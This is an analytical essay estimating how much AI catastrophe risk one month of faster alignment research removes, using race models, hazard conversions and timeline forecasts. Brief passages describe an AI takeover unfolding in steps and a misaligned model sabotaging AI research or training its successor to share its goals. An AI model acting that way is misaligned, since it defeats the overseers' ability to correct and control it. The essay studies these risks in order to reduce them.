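# How Much Catastrophe Risk One Month of Faster Alignment Research Removes: The Calculations and Their Assumptions

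## What the estimate measures

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. One way to measure its value is to estimate how much the chance of an AI catastrophe would fall if the researchers succeeded one month sooner.

Published estimates of the risk removed per month differ about a hundredfold. A blog post, *The benefit of intervening sooner*, considers a plan that takes decades and finds that starting it five years earlier lowers the chance of ruin by about two percentage points, or 0.03 to 0.04 of a point per month. In a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States uses a lead of roughly a year over China to slow down, and the risk of AI takeover drops from 75 percent to around 40, or nearly 3 points per month. Neither source gives a monthly figure,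 so both are calculated here by division. The two also measure slightly different things, because the first starts a plan earlier while the second slows AI and adds outside risk assessors. But that explains little of the hundredfold gap, most of which comes from different assumptions about how fast AI is coming and how much alignment work remains.

### What counts as research, catastrophe and a forecast

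The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists three kinds of safety research: alignment in the narrow sense, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), and testing. An estimate of how much risk one month of faster alignment research removes should include all three, because a developer who had trained a perfectly well-behaved system could not rely on it without a way to verify its behavior.

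Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is also Gan's definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. According to the report, loss of control requires an AI system that has the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way. Alignment research mainly addresses the propensity. The definition excludes mass unemployment and terrorism aided by an obedient AI, however bad either might be. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

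Even with the definition settled, the moment of catastrophe is hard to date. The AI Futures Project points out that a takeover would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. An early marker might be that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own datacenter, and a late one that more than a billion people are dead. Governments may have lost the power to intervene long before the late marker, so if a model needs a deadline, the better choice is the point when AI becomes *able* to cause the catastrophe.

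Forecasts of that point are called AI timelines. A timeline is a probability distribution over dates, although people often quote only its middle. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task arrives before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that is too fast, because the recent evidence is about automating AI research and doesn't show whether such automation leads to superintelligence. Neither milestone is exactly the point at which AI could take over, so anyone who uses a timeline in the calculation has to decide which milestone to use in place of that point.

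### A race between two dates

The simplest version of the calculation, a fixed-work model, assumes that making AI safe takes a fixed but unknown amount of work, and that the outcome depends only on whether this work is finished in time. Two dates are uncertain. The *arrival date* is when AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe first exists. The *finishing date* is when researchers have done enough alignment work to make such AI safe. The *gap* is the finishing date minus the arrival date, so a positive gap means the research came too late.

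*The benefit of intervening sooner* has this structure. It treats the two dates as independent, so alignment is no more or less likely to be easy in worlds where AI arrives early. It also assumes that ruin is certain without the completed plan. The post acknowledges that neither assumption is especially realistic. The second is easy to relax, since the answer shrinks in proportion if some of the late worlds would escape ruin anyway.

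Finishing alignment research a month sooner usually makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose there are ten possible worlds, all equally likely as far as anyone can tell. In four, the researchers finish years before the AI arrives. In five, the AI arrives first, and the researchers would have needed another three to thirty years. In the tenth, the AI arrives three weeks before they finish. Catastrophe follows in six of the ten worlds, and finishing a month sooner would prevent it only in the tenth.

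If alignment research finishes one month earlier in all ten worlds, the four safe worlds stay safe. The five in which it finishes years too late still end in catastrophe, because finishing two years and eleven months late instead of three years late doesn't prevent it. Only the tenth world goes from catastrophe to safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 60 percent to 50 percent.

All of the benefit comes from that one close race, and it has to be close in the right way. Had the researchers been six weeks late instead of three, a single month would have achieved nothing and a second month would have saved the world. Had they been three weeks early, the extra month would have been a comfort and no more. What the estimate measures, then, is the probability that the gap lies between zero and one month. (The formula for two uncertain dates is a way of computing this.)

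Ten points per month is far more than any of the published figures, but only because each of the ten worlds counts for ten points. In this model, the published figures differ in how often the research misses its deadline by less than a month. The high figure of 3 points means this happens in about 3 worlds out of 100, and the low figure means it happens in 3 or 4 out of 10,000.

It also follows that the chance of catastrophe doesn't determine how much a month is worth. Suppose two people both put the risk at 60 percent. One thinks AI will arrive in about ten years and alignment is either nearly complete or fifty years off. The other expects AI to arrive and alignment to be finished within the same two years, but can't say which will come first. A month is worth a good deal on the second person's view but next to nothing on the first's, because hardly any of the scenarios the first person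 imagines have AI and finished alignment arriving close together.

### Percentage points, relative reductions and hazard

In the ten worlds, risk fell from 60 percent to 50 percent. This is a drop of 10 percentage points, or a relative reduction of about 17 percent, because one of the six catastrophes no longer happens. Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell from a percent sign alone which one the writer means.

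*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by "approximately 1%". This must mean one percentage point a year, or about 0.08 percentage points a month, because the paper starts from a risk of 50 percent and equates its estimate with solving the problem in about 50 years. A relative reduction of 1 percent a year would still leave a risk of about 30 percent after 50 years.

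The third unit is cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over time. The hazard is the rate per month at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. In Gan's example, the hazard stays at 1 percent a month for twelve months, which adds up to 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over that year is a little lower, about 11 percent, because a catastrophe can happen only once. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Unlike a probability, H can exceed 1. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

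The same reduction in risk can look much larger in hazard than in percentage points. In another paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models companies racing through the last stretch of AI development and calculates how much one more month of delay reduces risk at the speed they choose. In a scenario where the risk at that speed is 75 percent, the result is 8.3 percent a month. This is a fall of 0.083 in cumulative hazard, from 1.386 to 1.303. Putting the new value into the formula gives a probability of 72.8 percent, so the month removes about 2.2 percentage points, or 2.9 percent of the original risk.

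The number of percentage points that a given fall in hazard removes depends on the starting risk. The table applies the same fall of 0.083 to other starting risks. Gan's 8.3 percent applies only to the 75 percent scenario, and the other rows just convert the same fall in hazard into points.

| Risk before | Risk after | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72.8% | 2.2 | 3% |
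| 50% | 45.7% | 4.3 | 9% |
| 25% | 18.5% | 6.5 | 26% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 7.8 | 78% |

For small changes, the fall in catastrophe risk is approximately the fall in hazard multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. At 75 percent risk, that chance is a quarter, so the fall in percentage points is about a quarter of the hazard figure. The percentage point per month is the most convenient common unit because it directly measures what people care about, the probability of catastrophe, and means the same whatever the starting risk.

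### Why anyone wants the figure

The estimate can help people choose between projects. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) sorts safety work by whether it is likely to produce results within the next 6 to 12 months, and concludes that most nontechnical people in the field are not working on anything that will. A per-month estimate allows for differences of degree, whereas this crude cutoff gives full credit to a project that produces results in month eleven and none to one that does so in month thirteen, even though the deadline itself may be off by years.

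To rank two alignment projects, it is mostly enough to know how many months each would save. The estimate in percentage points of risk is needed when comparing an alignment project with a different kind of work, such as preventing pandemics, or when saving the month would itself add risk.

The estimate can also be used to compare delaying AI with speeding up research. In the fixed-work model, AI arriving a month later changes the gap by exactly as much as research finishing a month earlier. A delay helps less if researchers need the more advanced AI in order to study it, since the delay then holds them up too. The AI company Anthropic has put off training its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's modeling this pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because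 other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland suspects that figure is slightly too low. A delay of 2 or 3 days removes about a quarter of a point of risk on the high published figure and a few thousandths of a point on the low one. A research project that brought the finishing date forward by a week would do more than the pause.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delay also adds risk, because a well-aligned superintelligence could remove most of the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. The paper weighs these dangers against its estimate that alignment research removes one point of risk per year. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add about 0.0001 of a point per year, so they are no reason to hurry, but risky new technologies such as synthetic biology might be. Delay makes sense as long as a year of waiting adds less than one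 point of other risk. If the estimate for alignment research is ten times higher or lower, this threshold changes by the same factor.

### Whether alignment is ever finished

The main objection to all this is that alignment may never be finished. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that no one could verify alignment as a property of a model and that training could not solve it permanently. Rare failures add up when systems run at large scale, and a group of AIs can go wrong even if each member is aligned. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) draws on the study of institutions to reach a similar view, describing alignment as a matter of governance that people manage imperfectly for as long as the systems operate. If that is right, alignment has no finishing date, and it makes little sense to ask what happens when that date comes a month sooner.

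We can still define a date when alignment is solved. One way is to set a risk threshold. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests calling the problem solved once the risk from the transition to superintelligence falls to about 1 in 1,000. Another way is to narrow the problem. Researchers might only need to align the first system capable of taking over, well enough that it can help align its successors, rather than every future system. Gan's racing model relies on a similar assumption, since it counts no danger after AI surpasses the top experts.

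The smaller job seems the better defense, because someone could complete it. A threshold gives a date but keeps the model all-or-nothing, which is the hardest part to believe. Under a threshold, research that had cut the risk to 1 in 900 by the arrival date could still count as a total failure.

A later section examines models in which alignment research has no finishing point. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the hazard of every later AI system, so research that stops early still protects people. Instead of a finishing date, these models require an estimate of how much protection a month of research provides, which, as Gan notes, nobody has measured.

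## The formula for two uncertain dates

A forecast spreads its probability over a continuous range of dates, so finding the chance of a close race takes an integral rather than a count of ten equally likely worlds. The integral uses one forecast of when AI arrives and another of when researchers finish. Converting the result into a change in catastrophe risk also requires the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives before researchers finish.

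### Deriving the formula

A is the date the AI arrives and D is the date the researchers finish, both in years from now, so the gap is G = D − A. As with the ten worlds, finishing sooner by a small time δ rescues only the worlds where G is between 0 and δ, meaning the AI arrives less than δ before the researchers would have finished.

We can find the probability of such worlds by starting with a known finishing date. Suppose the researchers will finish exactly six years from now. Finishing a month sooner helps if the AI arrives in the last month of those six years. The chance of that is about one month multiplied by the density of the arrival date at that point (its probability per unit of time). If the AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving in any given month around then, the gain is 1 percentage point.

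In reality the finishing date is uncertain too. We therefore repeat the calculation for every possible finishing date and average the answers, giving each date a weight equal to its probability. Write f_A(t) for the density of the arrival date at time t, and f_D(t) for the density of the finishing date. The average is:

gain ≈ δ × ∫ f_D(t) · f_A(t) dt

The integral equals the density of the gap at zero only if the two dates are independent, because it uses the same arrival forecast whatever the finishing date is. If the dates are linked, the formula needs the density of arrival at t *given* that the research finishes at t, in place of f_A(t). A later section covers how much difference that makes.

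The integral can also be read as a sum over months. Each month contributes the chance that the research finishes in that month multiplied by the chance that the AI arrives in it. If each date is equally likely to fall in any of the next 100 months, each product is 1/100 × 1/100 and the 100 products add up to 1/100, so a month of faster research is worth one percentage point. If instead the AI is sure to arrive within the next 100 months and the research is sure to take more than 200, every product is zero, so a month of faster research is worth nothing.

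The formula also gives an upper limit on the risk removed. The integral is a weighted average of the arrival density, so it can't be larger than the highest value of that density. For the same reason, it can't be larger than the highest value of the finishing density. Someone who treats the two dates as independent and gives AI at most a 1 percent chance of arriving in any one month therefore can't consistently claim that a month of faster research removes more than about one percentage point of risk.

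So far the gain is a fall in the chance that the research is late. To get the fall in catastrophe risk, multiply it by c, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives before researchers finish:

risk = c × P(D > A)

gain ≈ c × δ × ∫ f_D(t) · f_A(t) dt

If finished research could still fail in use, the multiplier c should be the chance of catastrophe before the research is complete minus the chance after. If those chances are 50 percent and 5 percent, c is 0.45.

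The formula uses c only for close races, where the researchers are within a month of finishing when the AI arrives. They would probably be in a better position than researchers who were still thirty years from finishing, since most of their methods would already work. An average of c over all the worlds where research is late would then be too high for the close races, making the estimated gain too high as well. The fixed-work model can't represent this difference because it treats research as either finished or unfinished.

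### Two normal distributions

When both forecasts are normal distributions (bell curves), nobody has to do the integral. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, so the gap has a bell curve of its own. Its mean, m, is the mean finishing date minus the mean arrival date. Its standard deviation, s, comes from the standard deviations of the two forecasts:

s² = σ_A² + σ_D²

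The squares add even though the gap is a subtraction, because an error in either forecast moves the gap, and independent errors reinforce each other as often as they cancel. The density of the gap at zero is then:

exp(−m²/2s²) / (s√(2π))

The factor 1/(s√(2π)) is the height of the bell curve at its peak, where the gap equals m. The exponential is the fraction of that height that remains where the gap is zero. A month of faster research removes the most risk when the forecasts imply that the two dates will probably be close together.

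Suppose the AI arrives in 5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the researchers finish in 8 years on average, with a standard deviation of 4 years. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any forecast. The mean gap is 3 years, and its standard deviation is the square root of 9 + 16, or 5 years.

Zero lies 3/5 of a standard deviation below the mean gap, and about 73 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so the research has about a 73 percent chance of being late. For the density, exp(−9/50) is 0.835, and 5 × √(2π) is 12.53. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points per year, which is **0.56 points per month**. Finishing one month sooner lowers the chance of being late from about 72.6 to 72.0 percent, which changes the outcome in roughly one world out of 180. If AI that arrives too early causes a catastrophe only half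 the time, the risk is 36 percent and the month removes 0.28 points.

We can also use these numbers to calculate when the close races would happen. Multiplying the two bell curves gives another bell curve, centered about 6.1 years from now with a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. So in about two thirds of the worlds that the extra month could save, the AI arrives between 3.7 and 8.5 years from now. The center is closer to the mean arrival date than to the mean finishing date because the arrival forecast is narrower.

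Normal distributions extend into the past. In the example, they imply a 5 percent chance that dangerous AI has already arrived and a 2 percent chance that the research is already complete. Cutting off the past and rescaling both curves raises the gain from 0.56 to 0.59 points, so the problem is small for these inputs. With wider forecasts or dates closer to the present, it would be better to use distributions that start today and compute the integral numerically.

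### A plan that takes forty years

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2022) models the same kind of race over a much longer period. The plan is to develop a method for raising human intelligence and then have the people who benefit from it solve alignment. The model assumes they have no chance of solving it in the first 20 years after the method exists. They then have to complete ten stages of inquiry in sequence, each taking two years on average. Solving alignment therefore takes about 40 years from the time the method exists, with a standard deviation of about 6. Meanwhile, AI has a 5 percent chance of ruining everything in each year that humanity reaches, so half of the total probability of ruin falls within the next 14 years.

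How much does it help to have the method in year 5 instead of year 10? Five years is too long for the approximation that multiplies a density by δ, so Benson-Tilsen adds up the probability over the whole interval. If the plan takes t years, the early start rescues the worlds in which the AI arrives after year t + 5, when the early plan is complete, and before year t + 10, when the late plan would have been. Averaging over the possible lengths of the plan gives:

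gain = ∫ f_X(t) · [F_A(t + 10) − F_A(t + 5)] dt

Here f_X(t) is the density of the plan's length and F_A(t) is the chance that the AI has arrived by year t. Benson-Tilsen evaluated the integral with a short computer program and got 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

Because the yearly risk is constant, it is possible to check this with a calculator. The chance that no AI has arrived by year u is 0.95^u. For a plan of length t, the gain is therefore:

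0.95^(t+5) − 0.95^(t+10) = 0.95^t × (0.95^5 − 0.95^10)

The part in brackets is the same for every t, and equals 0.774 − 0.599 = 0.175. It remains to average 0.95^t over the possible lengths of the plan. The first 20 years contribute a factor of 0.95^20, which is 0.358. Each of the ten stages has an exponentially distributed length with a mean of two years, and contributes a factor of 1/(1 + 2λ), where λ = −ln 0.95 = 0.0513 is the continuous rate that corresponds to 5 percent a year. One stage gives 0.907 and ten stages give 0.377. Multiplying everything together:

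0.358 × 0.377 × 0.175 = 0.0236

This agrees with the published 0.023, which averages about 0.04 percentage points per month over the 60 months between year 5 and year 10.

The factors also explain why the gain is so small. The first two multiply to 0.135, the chance that AI does not arrive before the plan is finished. In the other 86 or 87 percent of worlds, the method would come too late even if we had it today. The 0.175 is the chance that the AI arrives between year 5 and year 10. We can multiply the two because the yearly risk is constant.

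The same speedup gains less when the method arrives later, because humanity is less likely to reach the years in which it would help. Having the method in year 10 instead of year 15 gains 0.018, or 0.03 percentage points per month. A ten-year speedup gains 0.042 if the method arrives in year 5 instead of year 15, but 0.032 if it arrives in year 10 instead of year 20.

Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb is that starting n years sooner lowers the probability of ruin by something like n/2 or n/3 percent. For five years, that is 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, which matches both five-year results above. The rule is based on a more general formula, f × n, where f is the yearly probability of ruin around the time the plan would be complete. The general formula is safer to use. In the illustrative example with normal distributions, finishing a year sooner lowers the chance of being late by about 7 points,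 some fourteen times the 0.5 points that n/2 gives, because both dates probably fall within the next decade or so.

The post also gives a simpler case that Benson-Tilsen calls implausible but that makes the general version easy to understand. If ruin has a 1 percent chance of falling in each of the next 100 years, then f is one percentage point per year whenever the plan finishes within the century. Each year gained is therefore worth about one percentage point times the chance that the plan takes less than 100 years.

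### What the calculation assumes

Benson-Tilsen treats ruin as certain without the plan, so c equals 1 in this calculation. If there were a one in three chance of escaping ruin for some other reason, the 0.04 points per month would fall to about 0.026. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the model is also optimistic about the plan itself. The model's amplified researchers have about a 93 percent chance of solving alignment within 50 years, and they always solve it eventually. Benson-Tilsen suggests reducing the gains to account for the chance that they never do, and concedes that it may not be possible to move such a plan forward by five or ten years.

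The assumption that the two dates are independent is harder to correct for, because it could fail in either direction. The 2026 post *FAQ* argues for using reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of human embryos, eggs and sperm, to produce exceptionally intelligent people. It argues that a credible program would weaken one of the main justifications for building advanced AI, which is that humanity needs it to achieve abundance. If so, starting the program sooner would push the arrival date back as well as bring the finishing date forward, and the formula would count only the change in the finishing date. The post presumes that the effect on AI development is not very large. But some of the exceptionally intelligent people might work on building AI, which would bring the arrival date forward.

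The *FAQ* also has a simpler version of the calculation, in which the plan's length is known. Suppose something makes the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50. The gain is the probability that AI would have arrived in between. If AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the gain is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 points. With a 10 percent chance each year, it is about 1 point. The table extends the calculation to lower yearly risks.

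| Yearly chance of AI ruin | Chance of reaching year 40 | Gain from safety in year 40, not 50 | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 6.4 points | 0.05 |
| 2% | 45% | 8.2 points | 0.07 |
| 3% | 30% | 7.8 points | 0.06 |
| 5% | 13% | 5.2 points | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.0 point | 0.01 |

The gain is largest at a yearly risk of about 2 percent. At lower risks, AI is unlikely to arrive in any given decade, including the one in which the speedup would make a difference. At higher risks, AI has usually arrived before year 40, so the plan comes too late with or without the speedup. Benson-Tilsen's fuller model shows the same pattern. The gain from having the method in year 10 instead of year 15 is 0.018 at a yearly risk of 5 percent and 0.031 at 3 percent. Someone who becomes less worried about AI in the near term therefore has reason to put a higher value on speeding up a plan this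 slow.

A constant yearly risk is a strong assumption, though, and it matters most for people who expect AI soon. A risk of 10 percent a year gives a 79 percent chance of AI within 15 years, close to the 80 percent that the *FAQ* uses as an example of too much confidence in short timelines. It also gives only a 1.5 percent chance of reaching year 40 without AI. But someone could give 80 percent to the next 15 years and still think that, if AI hasn't come by then, the field has probably hit an obstacle that could last for generations. If that person spreads the other 20 percent evenly over the following 85 years, the decade between year 40 and year 50 gets 2.4 percentage points instead of 1. The value of the plan therefore differs by more than a factor of two between the two forecasts, even though both give about the same chance of AI within 15 years.

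This is a problem for using the 0.04 figure as the value of a month of ordinary alignment research. The figure depends on what happens around 2070, when the plan would be complete, but if the forecasts of AI in the next few years are right, current research has to be useful much sooner.

### The level of risk and its slope

The value of a month is how much the chance that research is late falls when research finishes one month earlier. People who build models of the two dates usually report the chance itself, which doesn't determine how quickly it falls. The next table shows how the two are related when the standard deviation of the gap stays at 5 years, as in the illustrative example, and only its mean changes.

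| Mean gap | Chance that research is late | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years late | 96% | 0.13 points |
| 6 years late | 88% | 0.32 points |
| 3 years late | 73% | 0.56 points |
| On time | 50% | 0.66 points |
| 3 years early | 27% | 0.56 points |
| 6 years early | 12% | 0.32 points |

A month of faster research removes as much risk when the research has a 73 percent chance of being late as when it has a 27 percent chance. When the research is behind on average, each month gained makes the next slightly more valuable, until the two average dates are the same. A whole year in the 73 percent case therefore removes 7.0 points, slightly more than twelve times the monthly figure.

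The benefit of a month of faster research can change greatly while the chance of being late stays the same. If all four numbers in the example are multiplied by ten, AI arrives in 50 years on average and researchers finish in 80, with standard deviations of 30 and 40 years. The chance of being late is still 73 percent, but finishing a month sooner lowers it by only 0.056 percentage points.

A published example of a level comes from *Safety timelines*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organization Apart Research. It began with a gathering in London where fourteen people drew their AI timelines on a whiteboard. They then tried to draw timelines for solving alignment, which very few of them had ever thought about, and those who gave an answer ended at 2037. Apart Research turned this into a normal distribution with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years, which the post calls illustrative.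 It then compared random draws from this distribution with draws from a forecast of artificial general intelligence on the prediction site Metaculus. The alignment date came first in 58.73 percent of cases.

Four digits are more precise than the whiteboard calculation justifies, but the method is sound for independent dates. It gives a 41 percent chance that the research is late, but doesn't show how much one month of faster research would lower that chance. The upper limit from earlier in this section gives a rough idea of that reduction. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years never has a density above 0.04 per year, so a month could lower the chance of being late by at most 0.33 percentage points, whatever the Metaculus forecast looked like.

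To get from lateness to catastrophe, Apart Research used the average estimate of 24 AI safety researchers, a 28.73 percent chance of doom from AI, and assumed that a solution to alignment would be 90 percent effective. With these figures, the risk is about 13.5 percent and the value of a month is no more than 0.09 points. But many estimates of doom already allow for the safety work that people expect to happen, a problem the post mentions in a footnote. Multiplying such an estimate by the chance that alignment is late counts that work twice, which makes both the risk and the value of a month too low. The multiplier c has to be the chance of catastrophe *given* that the research is late, which surveys rarely measure.

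A more elaborate model shows how much the level of risk can change when the order of events can vary. One common way to estimate AI risk is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe, without asking when each step happens. A simulation based on a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk keeps those steps but gives them dates. It has three possible outcomes: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment that removes the risk completely, and an unrelated disaster, such as a deadly pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government, that preempts an AI catastrophe. The simulation draws dates at random from the survey answers thousands of times and counts how often each outcome comes first.

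Multiplying the survey's probabilities gives a 9.8 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The race gives 6.7 percent, about a third lower, partly because about a fifth of the answers put alignment strictly before catastrophe and random draws give those answers some weight. A model that used only the medians would have alignment arrive too late every time, since the median answers put catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and alignment in 2060. Some of the drop comes from runs in which a different disaster happens first, rather than from catastrophe being avoided. This calculation may also double count, as the Apart Research calculation does, if respondents had already allowed for alignment research when they gave their probabilities.

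The fall from 9.8 to 6.7 percent comes from changing the model, not from faster research. Getting a slope requires moving a date and rerunning the simulation. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk of AI catastrophe. Each year of delay raises the chance that humanity survives to a good future with AI by about 0.1 percentage points, although the model's builder doubts it is good enough to support this number. Apart from allowing more time for other disasters, a year's delay has the same effect as finishing the research a year sooner, so finishing a month sooner raises the chance by about 0.008 percentage points, a fifth of Benson-Tilsen's figure.

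Most of that difference comes from c. Benson-Tilsen's model assumes that every world without a solution ends in ruin, whereas the survey's probabilities imply that AI goes catastrophically out of control only about a tenth of the time, even if the timing of alignment research is ignored. Replacing that tenth with certainty would make the same delay worth roughly 0.08 points a month, about twice Benson-Tilsen's figure instead of a fifth of it.

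## The first input: when dangerous AI arrives

The formula multiplies two densities, so a timeline forecast affects the answer only through the chance it gives to dangerous AI arriving around the time the researchers finish. Forecasts with the same median can differ on that chance. Two people can both think dangerous AI is as likely to arrive before 2031 as later, while one gives each month of 2030 a 3 percent chance and the other gives each month half a percent. If the researchers finish in 2030, a month of faster research removes six times as much risk under the first forecast as under the second.

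### From quantiles to a chance per month

Forecasters usually publish quantiles, such as the date by which they think AI has a 25 percent chance of arriving, rather than densities. Dividing the difference in probability between two such dates by the number of months separating them gives the average chance of arrival per month.

In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, for example, Brendan Halstead forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Halstead gives this a 60 percent chance of happening by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The first 60 percentage points are spread over the 40.5 months from mid-August 2026 to January 2030, an average of 1.5 points per month. The next 20 points are spread over 60 months, an average of 0.33 points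 per month.

If alignment research had to be finished before automated coding arrives, finishing a month sooner would therefore lower the chance of being late by 1.5 percentage points for research due in 2028 and by a third of a point for research due in 2032. These figures are averages over each interval, so the probability density must be at least that high somewhere within it.

The formula uses the monthly chance of arrival as estimated today. Halstead gives a 40 percent chance that there is still no Automated Coder by January 2030. If that happens, the chance per month from that point is 0.33 percent divided by 0.4, or about 0.8 percent. Putting that larger number into the formula would ignore the 60 percent chance that an Automated Coder arrives before then.

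Speeding up research by a month can also become more valuable when a forecast moves later. After some disappointing evidence, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 percent, the estimate at the beginning of the year, to 15 percent. The probability by the start of 2033 fell less, from 50 to 45 percent. The chance of full automation arriving between those two dates therefore rose from 25 to 30 percent, or from an average of 0.52 to 0.63 percentage points per month. Speeding up research due to finish in those four years became more valuable because AI was less likely to have arrived first.

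### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on December 31, 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Since then, the forecasts have mostly moved earlier. At the start of 2026, Eli Lifland's median for AI that surpasses top experts was January 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that surpasses top experts moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that the length of the programming tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had expected.

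The August update moved the dates slightly closer again. The Q3.5 update by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028. Spread over the 13 months from the start of December 2026, that is an average of 2.7 to 5 percentage points per month.

About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters give a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. This implies a 25% chance that it arrives within the next 16 months or so, or about 1.6 percentage points per month. The average falls to 0.8 points per month over the 31 months from March 2028 to the median date, and to 0.35 points per month over the following 71 months.

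Other experts expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts give a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by around 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent by those dates, so the unconditional chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. It rises fastest between 2039 and 2050, by 0.15 percentage points per month.

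| Forecast | Milestone | Months with the highest density | Chance per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, Q3.5 update | AI surpasses top experts | Before 2028 | 2.7–5.0 points |
| Metaculus | First general AI | Before April 2028 | 1.6 points |
| Halstead, August update | Automated Coder | Before 2030 | 1.5 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2039 to 2050 | 0.15 points |

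The integral can't exceed the highest arrival density, so the last column gives a rough ceiling on the value of a month. Someone who accepts the expert panel's forecast can't value a month at much more than 0.15 points, however sure they are of when the researchers will finish. The ceilings differ by a factor of about 20 to 30, so the arrival forecast alone could account for much of the hundredfold range in published estimates.

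Part of that difference comes from the questions. The expert panel's survey counts AGI as having arrived only when it outperforms a very good human professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and a majority of the panel agrees that it exists. An AI could be dangerous well before that. The survey also closed in May, and opinion elsewhere has changed a lot since.

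The AI Futures Project's numbers are probably too high for a different reason. Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. The formula requires the date when AI will actually arrive, which governments or companies might delay. Allowing for such delays would move some of the probability later and lower the density over the next year or two.

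### Which milestone is the deadline

All of these milestones are proxies for the date dangerous AI arrives. An Automated Coder might write excellent software and still be unable to take over. Its arrival is arguably still the right deadline, because once AI does most of the work of AI research, a misaligned model could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its goals. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting which models companies can use for research, partly to delay when AI can do this.

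At the other extreme, a deadline set at the visible takeover could be years too late. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland discusses a scenario in which superintelligence exists by December 2027, life goes on more or less normally for two years, and the AI takes over in 2030. He puts the point of no return at the end of 2027. In that scenario, a model with a 2030 deadline would count two years of research that could no longer help.

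AI that surpasses top experts seems the best available stand-in for dangerous AI. It has its own forecast, and it is closer than automated coding to the ability to take over. Someone with only a forecast for automated coding can add the takeoff period, the time between the two milestones. In one example, the AI Futures Project assumes this period lasts a year and a half at full speed.

If the takeoff period is exactly 18 months, the distribution moves 18 months later and keeps its shape. If its length is uncertain, the distribution also spreads out. The next table shows both cases for Halstead's forecast, treating the density as constant within each interval. The last column assumes the takeoff period is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 36 months, so its average is still 18 months.

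| Research due to finish | Deadline: Automated Coder | Exactly 18 months later | 0 to 36 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 1.5 points | 0 | 0.7 points |
| January 2029 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| July 2030 | 0.3 points | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| January 2032 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

For research due to finish in July 2030, changing the deadline from automated coding to the later milestone makes a month more than four times as valuable. Automated coding will probably have arrived by then, but it is still uncertain whether the research will finish before the later milestone. For research due in January 2028, the same change makes a month less valuable. Uncertainty about the takeoff period makes both changes less abrupt.

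Real uncertainty about the length of takeoff is much wider than 0 to 36 months. Lifland told Filan that the median time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, with a 20% chance that it is more than ten. Halstead thinks such long takeoffs are less likely than the group's model implies, because the model leaves out AI speeding up chip production. In the August update, Halstead therefore caps takeoff length in many of the simulation runs, often at two, five or ten years. Halstead also sets a six-month minimum in a quarter of the runs, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. Tadepalli's doubt about whether automated research leads to superintelligence amounts to giving long takeoffs more probability.

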